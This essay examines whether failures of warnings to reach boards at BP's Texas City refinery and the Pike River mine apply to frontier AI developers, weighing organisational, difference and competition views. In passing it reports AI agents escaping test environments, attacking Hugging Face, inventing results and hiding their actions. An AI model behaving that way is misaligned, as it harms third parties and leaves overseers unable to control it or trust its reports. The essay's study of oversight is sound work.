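# How far board failures in high-hazard industries transfer to AI developers

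## How warnings failed to reach industrial boards

A company's board of directors appoints the chief executive, can remove that person, and oversees management on behalf of the owners. In a high-hazard industry, such as oil refining, mining or nuclear power, one failure can kill many people, and the board oversees that danger too. After several industrial disasters, investigators found that people inside the company had known of the risk for months or years, but the directors had either not heard of it or had heard of it in a form that hid how serious it was. Whether the same can happen at AI developers is a newer question. The board of a frontier AI developer, a company that trains AI models at or near the highest level of capability, has a comparable task. Its directors must also oversee a rare and severe kind of harm, and must rely largely on what the company's managers tell them.

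Most directors of a large company work for it part-time. They meet several times a year, often hold other jobs, and read papers written by the company's staff. BP, the British oil company, had a board of this kind, and the 2005 explosion at one of its refineries left an unusually full record of how warnings can fail to reach directors. According to *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007), a report by the U.S. Chemical Safety Board, the federal agency that investigates chemical accidents, BP's shareholders elected a board of executives and outsiders each year. The board set goals, made broad policy and monitored the group chief executive, but left the daily running of the business to management. Directors in that position cannot check refinery pipes for thinning themselves. They rely on what they are told by the managers whose work they are supposed to judge.

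This danger falls under what the oil and chemical industries call process safety, the prevention of rare large accidents such as explosions, fires and toxic releases. Personal safety concerns everyday injuries, such as those from falls and vehicle accidents, which usually hurt one worker at a time. The BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007), which BP set up after the explosion, uses this distinction throughout its findings. It is usually called the Baker panel, after its chairman, the former US secretary of state James Baker. The two kinds of safety require different work. Gloves, handrails and seat belts do nothing about corroded metal, a dead alarm or an overfilled tower, so a refinery can be good at personal safety while its process safety gets steadily worse.

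A finding from such a case transfers if it also holds for AI developers, and sometimes only part of it does. A cause transfers if the same mechanism operates in both places. For example, managers in any industry may come to reward whatever is easiest to count. A single case transfers only if the circumstances that mattered were not peculiar to it, and BP's refinery had many peculiarities, including old equipment, a decade of budget cuts and a recent merger. A remedy may not transfer even where the cause does, because it relies on something that the new setting lacks, such as an inspector who knows what a sound pipe looks like. Safety specialists tend to be confident that causes transfer. A former British safety inspector who writes as Human Factors 101 holds that people and organisations fail in similar ways whatever the industry, and the Chemical Safety Board took its method for the BP case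 from the inquiry into the loss of the space shuttle *Columbia*. Neither example shows whether remedies transfer.

### The explosion at Texas City

On 23 March 2005 workers at BP's refinery in Texas City, then the third-largest in the United States, were restarting a unit after maintenance. For more than three hours they pumped flammable liquid into a 170-foot tower without drawing any off. At 1:04 p.m. the control screen showed about 8 feet of liquid when the tower actually held 158 feet. The liquid overflowed into a pipe at the top, forced open the relief valves and shot out of a vent stack that had no flare to burn it off. At 1:20 vapour from the liquid exploded, killing 15 people and injuring more than 170. All the dead were in or near office trailers that BP had allowed to be placed near the vent.

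Two inquiries followed. The Chemical Safety Board looked for the causes of the accident, including causes in BP's head office in London. The Baker panel, which was instructed not to apportion blame, studied how BP managed process safety at all five of its US refineries. The panel's members and staff interviewed more than 700 people.

Both inquiries found many warnings. The Chemical Safety Board traced them back to 2002, when a new site director ordered a study of BP's Texas City refinery. The study recorded more than 80 leaks of flammable material in two years and described "serious concerns about the potential for a major site incident". Executives in London received a copy. A follow-up analysis linked the plant's poor condition to maintenance spending, which had fallen by 41% between 1992 and 1999. In 2003 BP's own auditors called the equipment's condition poor. In March 2004 a furnace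 pipe burst, and the fire did $30 million of damage. A contractor died in a fall that May, and hot water and steam killed two more workers in September. In November managers showed the site's supervisors a slide that read "Texas City is not a safe place to work". In January 2005 consultants from the Telos Group, who had surveyed 1,080 employees, told the refinery's leaders that they had never encountered such "intensity of worry" about a catastrophe among the people nearest the equipment. The site's 2005 safety plan, dated eight days before the explosion, listed as likely that the refinery would kill someone within 12 to 18 months.

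*Failure to Learn* (Hopkins, 2008), the best-known book on the Texas City accident, takes its title from the many warning signs that preceded the accident. Andrew Hopkins, an Australian expert on industrial accidents, had argued in earlier work that before a major accident someone in the organisation usually knows what is wrong, but the people who make decisions either don't know or don't act. The Chemical Safety Board drew on that work, and Texas City closely fits the pattern it describes.

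It also fits an earlier episode at BP. In 2000 the company had three serious incidents, none of them fatal, in two weeks at its complex in Grangemouth, Scotland. The British regulator concluded, among other things, that boards should monitor the risk of major accidents and that injury figures were a poor guide to it. BP's chief executive told staff that the company would learn from the episode. The Baker panel compared the findings on Grangemouth with those on Texas City and called the resemblance "striking". Both described weak accountability, a poor grasp of process safety, the wrong measurements and unfinished corrective work. The panel thought BP had treated the Grangemouth incidents largely as separate events. The lessons had not reached Texas City, although both sites belonged to the same company and the same industry.

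### Pike River

Besides Texas City, documented cases of this kind include Boeing's 737 MAX airliner and the Pike River coal mine in New Zealand, where methane exploded on 19 November 2010 and 29 men died.

New Zealand's Royal Commission on the Pike River Coal Mine Tragedy found in 2012 that workers and underground supervisors had complained of excess methane for months (RNZ, 2012). In the last 48 days before the explosion, there were 21 reports of methane at explosive levels. Yet four days before the explosion, the mine manager told the board that gas was more of a daily nuisance than a significant problem, according to Human Factors 101's *Pike River mine disaster*. The manager may have believed this, since gas that is often present without exploding begins to seem like a nuisance. That is a good reason for a board to ask for the number of gas reports as well as the manager's opinion of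 them.

Pike River's board had formal committees for audit, for pay, and for health, safety and the environment, but it seems to have had no one who knew the hazard. The Royal Commission on the Pike River Coal Mine Tragedy noted that apparently none of the directors had experience of underground coal mining. One had made a career in metal mining, one was a mechanical engineer, one chaired an oil and gas company, and two represented Indian coke producers that held shares in the company. BP's board also had a committee that oversaw safety, but no director with a background in refining or process safety.

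The Pike River directors also assumed that management would bring problems to them. Meanwhile, the company was short of money and behind on production. World Coal's *Pike River mine deaths could have been prevented* reports that the commissioners traced the tragedy to a drive for coal before the mine was ready. The commissioners also found that the board had not ensured that anyone was managing health and safety properly, a judgement Caruana quoted at the time in *Pike report passes damning indictment on management neglect*. Pike River had a safety committee that could receive warnings, but this did not make up for directors who waited for warnings to come.

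### Six filters

A filter is any feature of an organisation that stops, delays or weakens a warning on its way to the board. The Texas City record shows at least six. They overlap, and a single warning could meet several in turn.

*A misleading measure* is a figure that managers read as a sign of safety although it tracks something else. At BP the figure was the recordable injury rate, the number of injuries and illnesses in a year for every 100 full-time workers. It is a poor guide to the risk of explosions, because most injuries come from accidents such as falls, and by definition it leaves out deaths. In July 2004, a few months after the furnace fire and a few weeks after the contractor's death, site managers told the visiting head of BP's refining and marketing business that their injury rate was the "best ever". Cost control determined half of the site's bonus and safety a tenth, and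 for 2003 and 2004 the injury rate was the only safety measure in the formula. BP's vice-president for safety in refining told the Chemical Safety Board that senior executives had considered intervening further at Texas City but held back because injury rates were improving. In the same period, leaks and similar releases at the site, which BP counted but did not tie to bonuses, rose from 399 a year to 607.

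In *Beware Sunny Days*, Caron (2021), a company lawyer, also draws on the case to warn that heavy pressure to lower a safety number may simply teach people to stop reporting incidents, and that pressure for fewer audit findings may lead to gentler audits. A measure that was already irrelevant can therefore become inaccurate as well.

Where a company places its safety specialists matters as much as what it measures. If they work under those responsible for output, they can reach the top only through managers who answer for production and cost. Before merging with BP in 1999, Amoco, the previous owner of the Texas City refinery, had a central process safety group that reported to a senior vice-president. BP broke up that structure. According to the forensic engineer Sean Brady, the process safety manager at Texas City then reported to a health and safety manager who focused on personal injuries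 and whose only safety incentive was tied to them. Both worked under a site leader with commercial targets, and the process safety manager had no reporting line to the safety staff at head office. Brady links this to Hopkins's remark that a company shows what it cares about by what it centralises. BP centralised its financial targets and left process safety to the sites. The Baker panel reached much the same view by looking at the top of the company. It found "a number of weak process safety voices" scattered around BP, while three executives, each also answerable for budgets and output, made the important decisions.

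Brady's account makes the process safety manager sound more isolated than the record supports. In August 2004 the manager told the plant's managers that Texas City accounted for over 90% of the year's process safety losses across all of BP's refineries, and in September told the site leader about poor scores on unfinished safety work. The manager could raise concerns and be heard, but had no power to change a budget or schedule.

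*Screening at the lowest level* happens when the people nearest the hazard, or their immediate managers, decide which events to pass on, so nobody above them sees the rest. The vent system that released the fatal cloud had been involved in eight earlier incidents. BP had no database record of three of them, recorded the other five as environmental releases, and investigated only two of the eight as safety incidents. In the five years before the explosion, the liquid in the same tower had risen beyond the range of its gauge in more than three-quarters of all startups. Each of those startups was arguably a near miss, an event that could have caused serious harm but did not. Operators did not report them, and managers did not check the computer records that would have shown them. People who run startups will see something that happens at most of them as normal, so it would be wrong to assume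 a cover-up.

Audit findings also stalled, but one level higher. BP's process safety auditors gave their report to the manager of the refinery they had inspected, who had wide discretion over how to respond. Little of this information reached senior executives, though they could have asked for it.

*Fear of speaking* keeps people silent when they expect blame or trouble. The team that investigated the March 2004 fire, which included the refinery's own maintenance manager, wrote "Bad news is not encouraged" and added that the site's incentives might encourage people to hide mistakes. The 2005 safety plan listed among its key risks that the site was not reporting every incident "in fear of consequences". By then the site leader had responded to the 2004 accidents by promising a "culture of discipline", with faster punishment for workers who broke rules, which is unlikely to have reduced that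 fear.

Fear did not silence the workforce entirely. The same workers talked freely to the Telos consultants, so they seem to have been more reluctant to volunteer bad news than to give it when an outsider asked. Some had stopped reporting dangerous conditions because, when they had done so before, they were told the unit could not be shut down just then. The Baker panel found that the atmosphere differed a great deal between refineries under the same board, and was open and trusting at Cherry Point, in Washington state, but not at Toledo or Texas City. Workers' willingness to report problems therefore appears to depend a good deal on local managers, and a board that visits only the best site will not learn about conditions at the others.

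*Paper compliance taken for safety* is the habit of treating a signed form or a closed file as proof that somebody has dealt with the danger. Before the explosion, staff at Texas City ticked off steps in the startup procedure that they had not carried out, and an earlier hazard review had classed an overfilled tower as not credible. Auditors found similar problems elsewhere in the company. In 2002 they found that the Cherry Point refinery had not tested certain fire-water systems. In 2005 auditors found that the tests had still not been done, but that the refinery had closed the file "with intent of compliance—not actual compliance". At Carson, in California, auditors found 62 pressure vessels overdue for inspection in 2002 and 166 in 2005.

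Many other findings stayed open. At the end of 2004, Texas City had completed only a third of the corrective actions from its process safety investigations. Its completion rate for all process safety work had fallen from 95% in 2002 to 79%, which the process safety manager attributed to a 2003 decision to remove the completion rate from the bonus formula. Falsely closing a finding hid it more than leaving it open, because it removed the finding from a list where someone senior might notice it. At BP, the refinery itself decided when a finding was closed, and nobody independent checked until the next audit, up to three years later.

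The last filter affects warnings that do travel upwards. *Softening in summaries* occurs when each level of a company condenses what it receives from the level below, losing detail and urgency even though every sentence may be true. BP's refineries each wrote an annual safety report. Staff in the refining business merged these into one, the wider refining and marketing division merged that with others, and staff then prepared a single account of the whole group for the board's committee. By the second merger, the figures for individual refineries had disappeared. This matters most when one site is far worse than the rest, because an average can conceal it. The division's report to the chief executive for 2004 described "real advancements" in safety and left out the three major accidents and three deaths at Texas City.

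### What BP's directors were told

Some safety warnings did reach a committee of BP's board, which complicates the theory of filters. The Chemical Safety Board states that the reports that went to executives and the board did not mention the three accidents of 2004, but this is too strong, at least for the Texas City fire. The Baker panel printed extracts from the papers of the board's Ethics and Environment Assurance Committee. The committee's report for 2003, evidently written the following year, names the fire and attributes it to inherited failings in process safety. The committee had already learned from the report for 2001 that a failure of process equipment "remains a high risk issue for the company". In the report for 2004, it was informed that there had been no real improvement in a widespread tolerance of breaches of basic safety rules.

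The directors had no way to judge how serious the problems were. They saw no comparison of refineries and no list of findings that auditors had made two or three times. According to the report for 2002, head office would track overdue inspections and leaks, but later reports mention neither. The reports presented each problem alongside management's response, usually a new standard or programme, and good news on injuries. For 2003, the committee read that major incidents related to the condition of equipment had fallen from 63 to 37. The panel took this comparison as a sign that its writers did not understand the subject, because serious process accidents are too rare for a one-year change to mean much.

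The panel concluded that a "substantial gulf" had separated BP's actual performance from the company's picture of it, and that the board had not ensured that management had an effective system for process safety. The panel called this a failure of best practice, not of legal duty. It never met the board and read only portions of some of the committee's minutes, so what the directors asked when they saw these reports is still largely unknown.

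A second difficulty is that warnings can reach executives who then fail to respond. Carolyn Merritt, who chaired the Chemical Safety Board, said that BP's executives and board "either did not get, or failed to respond to" the audits and risk information, as Claims Journal (2007) reported. These are very different failures, and the record contains both. In February 2005, five weeks before the explosion, refinery managers gave BP's vice-president for refining a presentation that covered the Telos findings, the three deaths, the overdue safety work and the budget cuts. The warning was still largely intact when it reached him, and he reported to the head of refining and marketing, who reported to the group chief executive. Shortly afterwards, the site leader told supervisors that senior executives had been full of praise for the site's progress and had raised everyone's bonus. Better channels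 to the board might have carried the warning further, but they would not have changed how the executives who already had it responded.

### The arithmetic of lost warnings

Most warnings can fail to reach the board even if each layer of management stops only a minority of them. Suppose, with figures invented for illustration, that a serious warning must pass through four layers and that each layer passes on 70% of the warnings it receives. Of 100 warnings, 70 get past the first layer, 49 the second, 34 the third and 24 the fourth. The board hears about a quarter of them, although every manager could truthfully say they had passed on most of the warnings they received.

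If each of the four layers of management passed on 90% of serious warnings instead of 70%, 66 out of 100 would reach the board instead of 24, but all four layers would have to improve at once. Adding a second route from the workforce to the board, such as an auditor who reports directly to the directors, could help nearly as much. If that route carried only half of all serious warnings, regardless of whether managers had passed them on, it would pick up 38 of the 76 that the managers lost and raise the total to 62.

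A second route helps only if it is independent of the first. If both go through the same executive, who can block on the second whatever failed to get through on the first, the board still hears 24 warnings out of 100. A company with an audit department, a reporting line for employees and a safety committee can therefore still have, in effect, a single route.

The calculation also overstates how well the organisation passes on warnings, because it treats each one as either delivered or lost. BP's committee heard about the furnace fire at Texas City, so the calculation counts that warning as fully delivered. But the committee heard about it as an example of inherited failings across the group, with a new standard already coming to deal with them.

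## Three views on whether the lesson transfers

At Texas City, warnings got lost because of bonuses, reporting lines, audit files and summaries, none of which is unique to oil refining. Researchers who hold the organisational view therefore expect warnings to get lost in the same ways at AI developers. Others hold the difference view, that AI developers are unlike refineries and mines in the ways that matter here. People who hold the competition view doubt that lost warnings are the main problem. They argue that AI executives warn of catastrophe in public and build anyway, so the pressures on a company matter more than what its directors hear.

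### The organisational view

In any large company, managers with deadlines and targets of their own decide what reaches the directors, whether the deadline is for restarting a refinery unit or releasing a model. Size alone causes some of this, because everyone in a very small company hears about a failed test, while in a large one somebody has to decide whether to pass it on. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had seven founders in 2021 and more than 5,000 employees when it first sold shares to the public in November 2026, according to *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026).

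AI researchers have drawn different lessons from older industries. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) compares AI with four industries and calls nuclear power the most direct parallel. It draws on a study by Juraku and Sugawara of how Japan governed its nuclear industry before the Fukushima disaster of 2011. The study found a "strategic overlooking of 'uncomfortable knowledge'", which let serious problems persist even though formal procedures were followed correctly. BP's Cherry Point refinery showed a milder form of this when it closed an audit finding without doing the tests. Kierans and colleagues fear that the pattern could recur where developers use their most advanced models internally for long periods, out of regulators' sight. They want companies to document why they accepted a risk, as well as that they followed the procedure.

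In *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, Campos, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) borrow methods of calculating risk from nuclear power and aviation. Engineers in those industries trace how an initial fault could lead step by step to a disaster, work backwards from the disaster to the faults that could cause it, and estimate how likely each path is. Campos and colleagues want AI developers to do the same and to set a limit on the total risk beforehand. One precedent they use is the US aviation regulator's limit of less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours, or about one in 114,000 years of continuous flying by a single aircraft. Each indicator of danger, such as a model's score on a hacking task, would have a threshold, and a model that crossed it would need safeguards of a stated strength.

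Such a scheme would make it harder to repeat BP's mistake with the injury rate, because someone would first have to show how the number relates to the disaster. AI has no equivalent of aviation's flight hours, so Campos and colleagues accept that for now developers will have to describe a harmful scenario and estimate its probability, partly by asking experts. A board might then receive a figure that looks as reliable as aviation's but is much less so. The paper also calls for board-level oversight of management's risk decisions and for auditors shielded from peer pressure. Developers' safety frameworks are the published rules by which they test models for dangerous abilities and decide what safeguards the models need. Campos and colleagues compared these frameworks with established practice and found that the frameworks generally did not draw on the literature on risk management.

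*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes outside audits of AI developers, modeled on those in finance and consumer product testing. Auditors would read internal records, interview staff and examine the whole company instead of one model at a time. The public might see a redacted report, but the board would get the full one, giving directors information that does not come through management. The proposal has four levels of assurance. Auditors could rule out serious deception by the company only at the highest level, and the top two levels are not yet feasible. Audits at BP could be up to three years apart, but Brundage and colleagues warn that the conclusions of an AI audit may become misleading within days or weeks because the systems change so often.

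These papers propose many remedies, but a sensible remedy doesn't show that AI developers have the problem it is meant to fix. The papers' claims about causes rest on analogy. Kierans and colleagues write that internal use of models "could replicate" the pattern that preceded Fukushima. That is a reason to look for the pattern in AI developers, but it doesn't show that it exists there.

### The difference view

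Kierans and colleagues cite two critics, both writing in 2025, who reject the nuclear comparison outright. Kapoor objects that nuclear weapons involve centralised control, clear physical constraints and distinct catastrophic events, and that none of these applies to AI. Baum argues that the sources and likelihood of an AI catastrophe are less clear than those of a nuclear one.

Kierans and colleagues reply to Kapoor that they have power stations in mind, not weapons, and are comparing an AI takeover with a reactor meltdown. This answers less than they suggest, because a reactor also has clear physical constraints and a meltdown is also a distinct event, so at least two of Kapoor's three differences remain. They concede more to Baum, but answer that researchers now have better catalogues of AI risks, which make it easier to borrow the safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe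 enough for a particular use. But a catalogue of what could go wrong does not settle how likely any of it is, which was half of Baum's point.

Neither objection, as Kierans and colleagues report it, is about boards. A manager might withhold bad news about a reactor or a language model, however different the two are. The difference view applies to directors only if the differences affect how a warning arises, is passed on or takes effect. Four main differences might do so.

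Refiners have learned from fires and deaths, at their own and other companies' sites, which warning signs to take seriously. AI developers have had few serious accidents to learn from, and none of the kind they fear most. Engineers can measure how thin a pipe has become and will largely agree on what the measurement means, whereas AI specialists often disagree about whether a test result indicates any real danger. Developers also restrict who may see the details of their models and the models' weaknesses, to keep out thieves and attackers, and these restrictions might exclude directors. Founders at some developers hold enough votes or influence to decide who governs the company, so even a well-informed board might be unable to act.

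The disagreement over evidence can extend to which harms matter most. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, an independent research group, says that since its first safety policy Anthropic has worried too much about future catastrophes and too little about harm from present systems, including ordinary chatbot errors. BP's process safety manager and its accountants might have disagreed about the cost of new pipes, but neither would have disputed that explosions were a risk to worry about.

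If the difference view is right, the idea of a filter may fit AI badly, because a filter can only block information that someone already has. At Texas City, the operators, the auditors and the process safety manager each knew part of what was wrong, and the failure lay in what happened to that knowledge. The danger in an AI model may lie in behaviour that nobody has seen yet, in which case nobody could report it, however good the reporting line.

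Even researchers sympathetic to borrowing safety practices from other industries expect to adapt them. Kierans and colleagues cite work by Rismani and colleagues, who applied established hazard-analysis methods from aviation and medical devices to machine learning. The methods found hazards but needed continuous monitoring after release to remain workable. This result fits a moderate version of the difference view, which holds that industrial practice is a reasonable starting point but not a reliable guide.

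### The competition view

Leaders of AI companies have warned about their own products for years, unlike BP executives, who took comfort from the injury rate. In 2023 the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be "a global priority" (CIO Dive). Anthropic told investors in its 2026 prospectus that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". When the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic that September, Fortune (2026) reported Coxon's view that staff there understood the risks well but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they believed no rival would behave as responsibly. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, publicly backed Coxon. Fortune (2026) reported the next day that Hubinger put the chance of extinction within a decade above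 10% and said Anthropic had no concrete plan for controlling superintelligent systems.

People can believe all this and still carry on. Suppose, using invented figures, that a board puts the chance of catastrophe at 10% if its own company is first to build a superintelligent system and 15% if a rival is, and thinks one of them will build it. A warning that raises the first figure to 12% is terrible news, but it gives the board no reason to stop, because 12% is still lower than 15%.

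The Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, makes a harsher version of the argument. On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, it published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. The statement says Anthropic warns that AI systems that improve themselves could escape human control, "yet races to build it first", and has "quietly weakened its safety pledges". It concludes that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company". *'Not a safe AI company'* (Constantin, 2026) explains that the charge about pledges refers to Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, from which, in February 2026, the company dropped its unilateral commitments to pause. By 24 November the statement had more than 1,000 signatories, according to *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). They include campaigners for a pause in AI development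 and people who want it to go as fast as possible, so they probably agree on little beyond the text.

The Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026), which announced the statement, criticizes a gap between Anthropic's safety branding and its conduct. It does not accuse Anthropic's leaders of being unaware of the danger. If the criticism is fair, giving the board better information would not fix the problem.

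Anthropic has answered such criticism in general terms. City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push* quotes a spokesperson who said, after Coxon resigned, that the company had "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry". The company pointed to its scaling policy and its capability evaluations, which test whether a model can do something dangerous, such as help with a cyberattack. Ten days after the November statement, Nolan quoted a spokesperson who did not mention the statement by name. The spokesperson said that Anthropic wanted "a race to the top on safety", in which AI companies would compete on safety because a careful company had shown that it could succeed commercially.

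Anthropic and its critics both blame competition, but they disagree about how much it excuses. In June 2026 the company proposed a worldwide temporary halt to frontier development, provided that no competitor used the pause to get ahead. Few people expect that condition to be met soon, according to The Star's *OpenAI, Anthropic warn of AI dangers* (2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and its co-founder Jared Kaplan also joined more than 1,000 AI workers in calling for international work on ways to slow development, according to City AM's *Anthropic researcher quits as colleague warns AI could ‘kill all humans’*. Nate Soares, who signed the November statement, replies in *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (posted as So8res, 2026) that anyone who takes on this work because others would do it worse has an even greater duty to change the circumstances that make it necessary.

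The legal scholar Roberto Tallarita reached a similar conclusion by asking what boards can do. He wrote *AI Is Testing the Limits of Corporate Governance* (2023) just after OpenAI's board had dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, for a lack of candour and then taken him back. As Board Agenda reported, Tallarita argued that a company serious about a social purpose has to limit the power of both investors and executives. Even then, an inventive structure will struggle against what the economists Luigi Zingales and Oliver Hart, who signed the November statement, call "amoral drift", the tendency of the profit motive to win in the end. Making directors independent of investors is not enough either, because it does not give anyone a reason to work hard for safety. Tallarita thinks the best hope for private governance is to make safety profitable. But once an AI system is beyond control, it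 is too late for a board to shut it down, so governments must regulate the danger and good governance can help only "in the transitional phase".

Tallarita recommends that AI boards have more "cognitive distance", meaning directors who see the risks differently from the developers. He suspects that the OpenAI board that dismissed Altman had too little because it contained so many AI experts. But the boards of BP and Pike River had the opposite problem, since apparently none of their directors knew the hazard at first hand. A board could probably have both expertise and distance if one or two directors could interpret test results and others did not share the industry's assumptions. Tallarita bases his larger argument, about directors' power and motives, on a single crisis, which began with a complaint that the chief executive had not been candid with the board.

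Regulation and liability can both change what an informed board decides. Strine (2025), a corporate-law scholar at the University of Pennsylvania, stresses that outside regulation remains important before asking how companies' internal governance might adapt to AI. On liability, Kierans and colleagues cite a 1932 American case about a tugboat without a working radio receiver. Going without one was common practice, but the radio was cheap compared with the lost cargo, so the tug's owner had still breached its duty of care. By that reasoning, an AI developer could not defend itself merely by showing that its rivals were just as careless. But liability has limits. In the United States, a 1957 law caps the nuclear industry's liability for an accident at the insurance available to it, and the damage from an AI catastrophe could likewise exceed what any company could pay.

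### General belief and specific knowledge

One reply to the competition view is that a director can believe the company's models might one day do great harm without knowing that a particular test went wrong last month. A director who knows about the failed test can name the model, the test and the person who has to act on the result. The general belief is the same before every release, so it gives no reason to delay one model rather than another.

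BP's leaders had a general belief in the danger, and the chief executive had promised after Grangemouth that the company would learn, but the board's committee never saw a comparison of refineries that could have singled out Texas City. AI executives can therefore warn the public of danger without knowing what is going wrong in their own companies. OpenAI's chief executive signed the 2023 statement on extinction, but The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that in 2026 the company's developers failed to notice its models escaping a test environment and attacking the AI platform Hugging Face. This incident shows that leaders can believe in a danger without knowing about a specific failure, but it is a poor example of warnings being filtered out before they reach leaders, because the developers had no warning to pass on.

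Competition can even make specific knowledge more important. The board in the invented example carries on because it puts its own company's risk at 10% and a rival's at 15%. It can estimate its own company's risk only from details such as failed tests, weak safeguards and overdue repairs. If somebody kept details from the board that would have raised its estimate to 16%, its reason for carrying on is wrong.

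The distinction does not refute the competition view, however. Hubinger's remark that Anthropic has no concrete plan is more than a general belief because it identifies a gap in the company's preparations. A director could demand a plan on that basis without seeing any test results. And BP's vice-president for refining had the details about Texas City five weeks before the explosion, yet the refinery kept running.

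### What each view predicts

If the organisational view is right, investigations of incidents at AI developers will often find that employees knew of the particular problem beforehand, while directors did not or had read a milder version. Warnings will have stopped for reasons familiar from BP, such as a reassuring measure, a safety team that reports to whoever is responsible for the launch, or a summary that hides the worst case in an average. Boards with a separate route to the workforce should also be better informed than boards without one. Evidence that directors regularly had the details in good time would count against this view. Public cases will tend to make the view look stronger than it is, because warnings that lead a board to act seldom make the news.

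If the difference view is right, boards of AI developers will fail in ways that have no close counterpart at BP or Pike River. Nobody will have detected the problem, experts will have disagreed about whether it was one, security rules will have kept it from the directors, or the directors will have known about it but had no power over a founder. Remedies borrowed from industry should also work less well than hoped, even at companies that adopt them in earnest. However, a feature of AI development supports this view only if high-hazard industries lack it, and nuclear power, for example, also has few large accidents and many secrets.

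On the competition view, executives and directors will usually have known the specifics and gone ahead anyway, so better reporting to the board will change little. Companies will behave differently only when their rivals, the courts or governments start to behave differently. An incident that plainly surprised executives would be evidence against this view. It would be stronger evidence if a developer held back a model because of a particular test result while its competitors kept releasing theirs.

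## Whether AI developers lack the accidents that teach industrial firms

The damage from a refinery explosion is obvious, and if it is bad enough, official investigators publish findings that other refineries can read. On the difference view, AI developers get few such lessons. An AI model's harm might be spread so thinly over millions of users that nobody can trace it. The model might help a criminal whom the police never catch. Or it might cause a catastrophe so large that nobody is left to apply the lesson. Directors who have never seen a warning come true have little basis for telling a serious warning from a false alarm.

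AI developers seem to lack the accidents that teach industrial firms partly because the comparison sets the whole history of oil refining against a handful of young companies. A board oversees one company for a few years, and most industrial boards see no disaster in that time either.

### Rare disasters and frequent reassurance

Suppose, with invented figures, that a refinery has a major explosion once every 1,000 years. A company with five refineries, as many as BP had in the United States, would expect one every 200 years. A director who served for nine years would have about a 4% chance of being on the board during an explosion. Pike River had been open for only about two years when it exploded, so its directors had no earlier disaster at the mine to learn from.

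Industrial boards get frequent news of smaller events, but it can mislead them, as the falling injury rate at BP's Texas City refinery did. A drop in injuries such as falls was a poor guide to the state of the refinery's pipes. AI developers also get frequent feedback, such as users' complaints about wrong answers, but a drop in complaints would be an equally poor guide to whether a model can break into other people's computers.

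So any advantage an industrial board has over an AI developer's board must come mainly from near misses and from disasters at other companies, rather than from disasters at its own.

### How aviation and nuclear power pool near misses

On 1 December 1974 a TWA crew approaching Dulles airport, near Washington, misunderstood an instruction, descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same kind of instruction and narrowly missed the same mountain. United had warned its own pilots, but TWA's pilots had not heard about the near miss.

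In 1976 the US aviation regulator arranged for NASA to run a reporting system for the whole industry. Pilots, air traffic controllers and mechanics report near misses, including their own mistakes. NASA's analysts remove the names, look for patterns and send out alerts. The regulator generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the person reported it within ten days. It matters that NASA receives the reports, because few pilots would admit mistakes to the body that can suspend their licence.

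Something similar happened in nuclear power. In September 1977 a valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and the operators misread their instruments and cut back the emergency cooling water. The reactor was running at low power, and they found the fault in about 20 minutes. An engineer at the manufacturer warned colleagues in writing that the same mistake at full power could damage the reactor's core. The manufacturer had still not passed this warning on to its other customers in March 1979, when a valve stuck open at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. The operators there made the same mistake, and about half the core melted.

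Nine months later, the American nuclear companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations. Plants send it reports of equipment failures and other unusual events, and its staff analyse them and circulate the important ones. Inspection teams that include people from other plants check whether each plant has acted on them, and the institute gives its confidential assessment to the company's chief executive. After Chernobyl, operators set up a similar worldwide body.

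Both schemes depend on conditions that AI developers only partly share. Pilots and reactor operators can usually recognize a near miss, and their equipment is similar enough that one company can learn from another's problems. American nuclear companies also mostly sold power in separate regions, so they lost little by being frank with each other. AI developers compete directly, and a full account of an incident might reveal how a company trains its models. But airlines also compete directly, and they still share information about near misses.

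The AI industry has begun to report its near misses. In May 2026 METR, a nonprofit that tests whether AI systems could cause catastrophes, published a report to which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI had contributed private information and their most capable internal models. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, the report described 44 incidents in which AI agents, models that carry out long tasks on their own, had deliberately acted against their users' intentions. Some had escaped from test environments or invented results, and some had tried to hide what they had done. This was a single voluntary exercise, far from the steady flow of reports that NASA receives, and METR has since asked developers to log such incidents systematically. But the incidents make it hard to argue that AI developers have no near misses to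 learn from.

### What a run of safe releases proves

The absence of accidents gives a board only limited evidence of safety. Suppose a developer has released 30 models without a catastrophe. If every release carried the same independent risk of 9.5%, the chance of 30 safe releases in a row would be (1 − 0.095)³⁰, or about 5%. The record therefore rules out risks above about 9.5% per release at 95% confidence, but it can't rule out lower ones.

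The real risk could be far below this bound, but the record is too short to show it. If the risk were 2% per release, which few people would accept for a catastrophe, the chance of 30 safe releases in a row would be 55%. The developer would need 299 safe releases to lower the bound to 1%, and almost 3,000 to lower it to 0.1%. AI developers can't gather evidence on that scale, whereas airlines can because they complete millions of flights a year.

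The 9.5% bound is too low because AI releases fit its assumptions poorly. A developer's models share training methods, safeguards and staff, so one hidden flaw could affect many of them. If the 30 releases formed three families of ten, and the models in each family succeeded or failed together, the developer would have only three independent trials and the bound would rise to 63%.

The releases are not comparable either, since each generation of models can do more than the last. The safe release of earlier models is therefore little evidence that a more capable one will be safe. The calculation also assumes that the company would know by now if something had gone wrong, which is doubtful for harm that is diffuse or hidden. If the catastrophe in question is human extinction, no board could find it in the company's record, because no one would be alive to look.

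Counting releases also leaves out the danger before release. OpenAI's most serious known accident, in 2026, came from a model it never meant to release.

### What OpenAI knew before the Hugging Face breach

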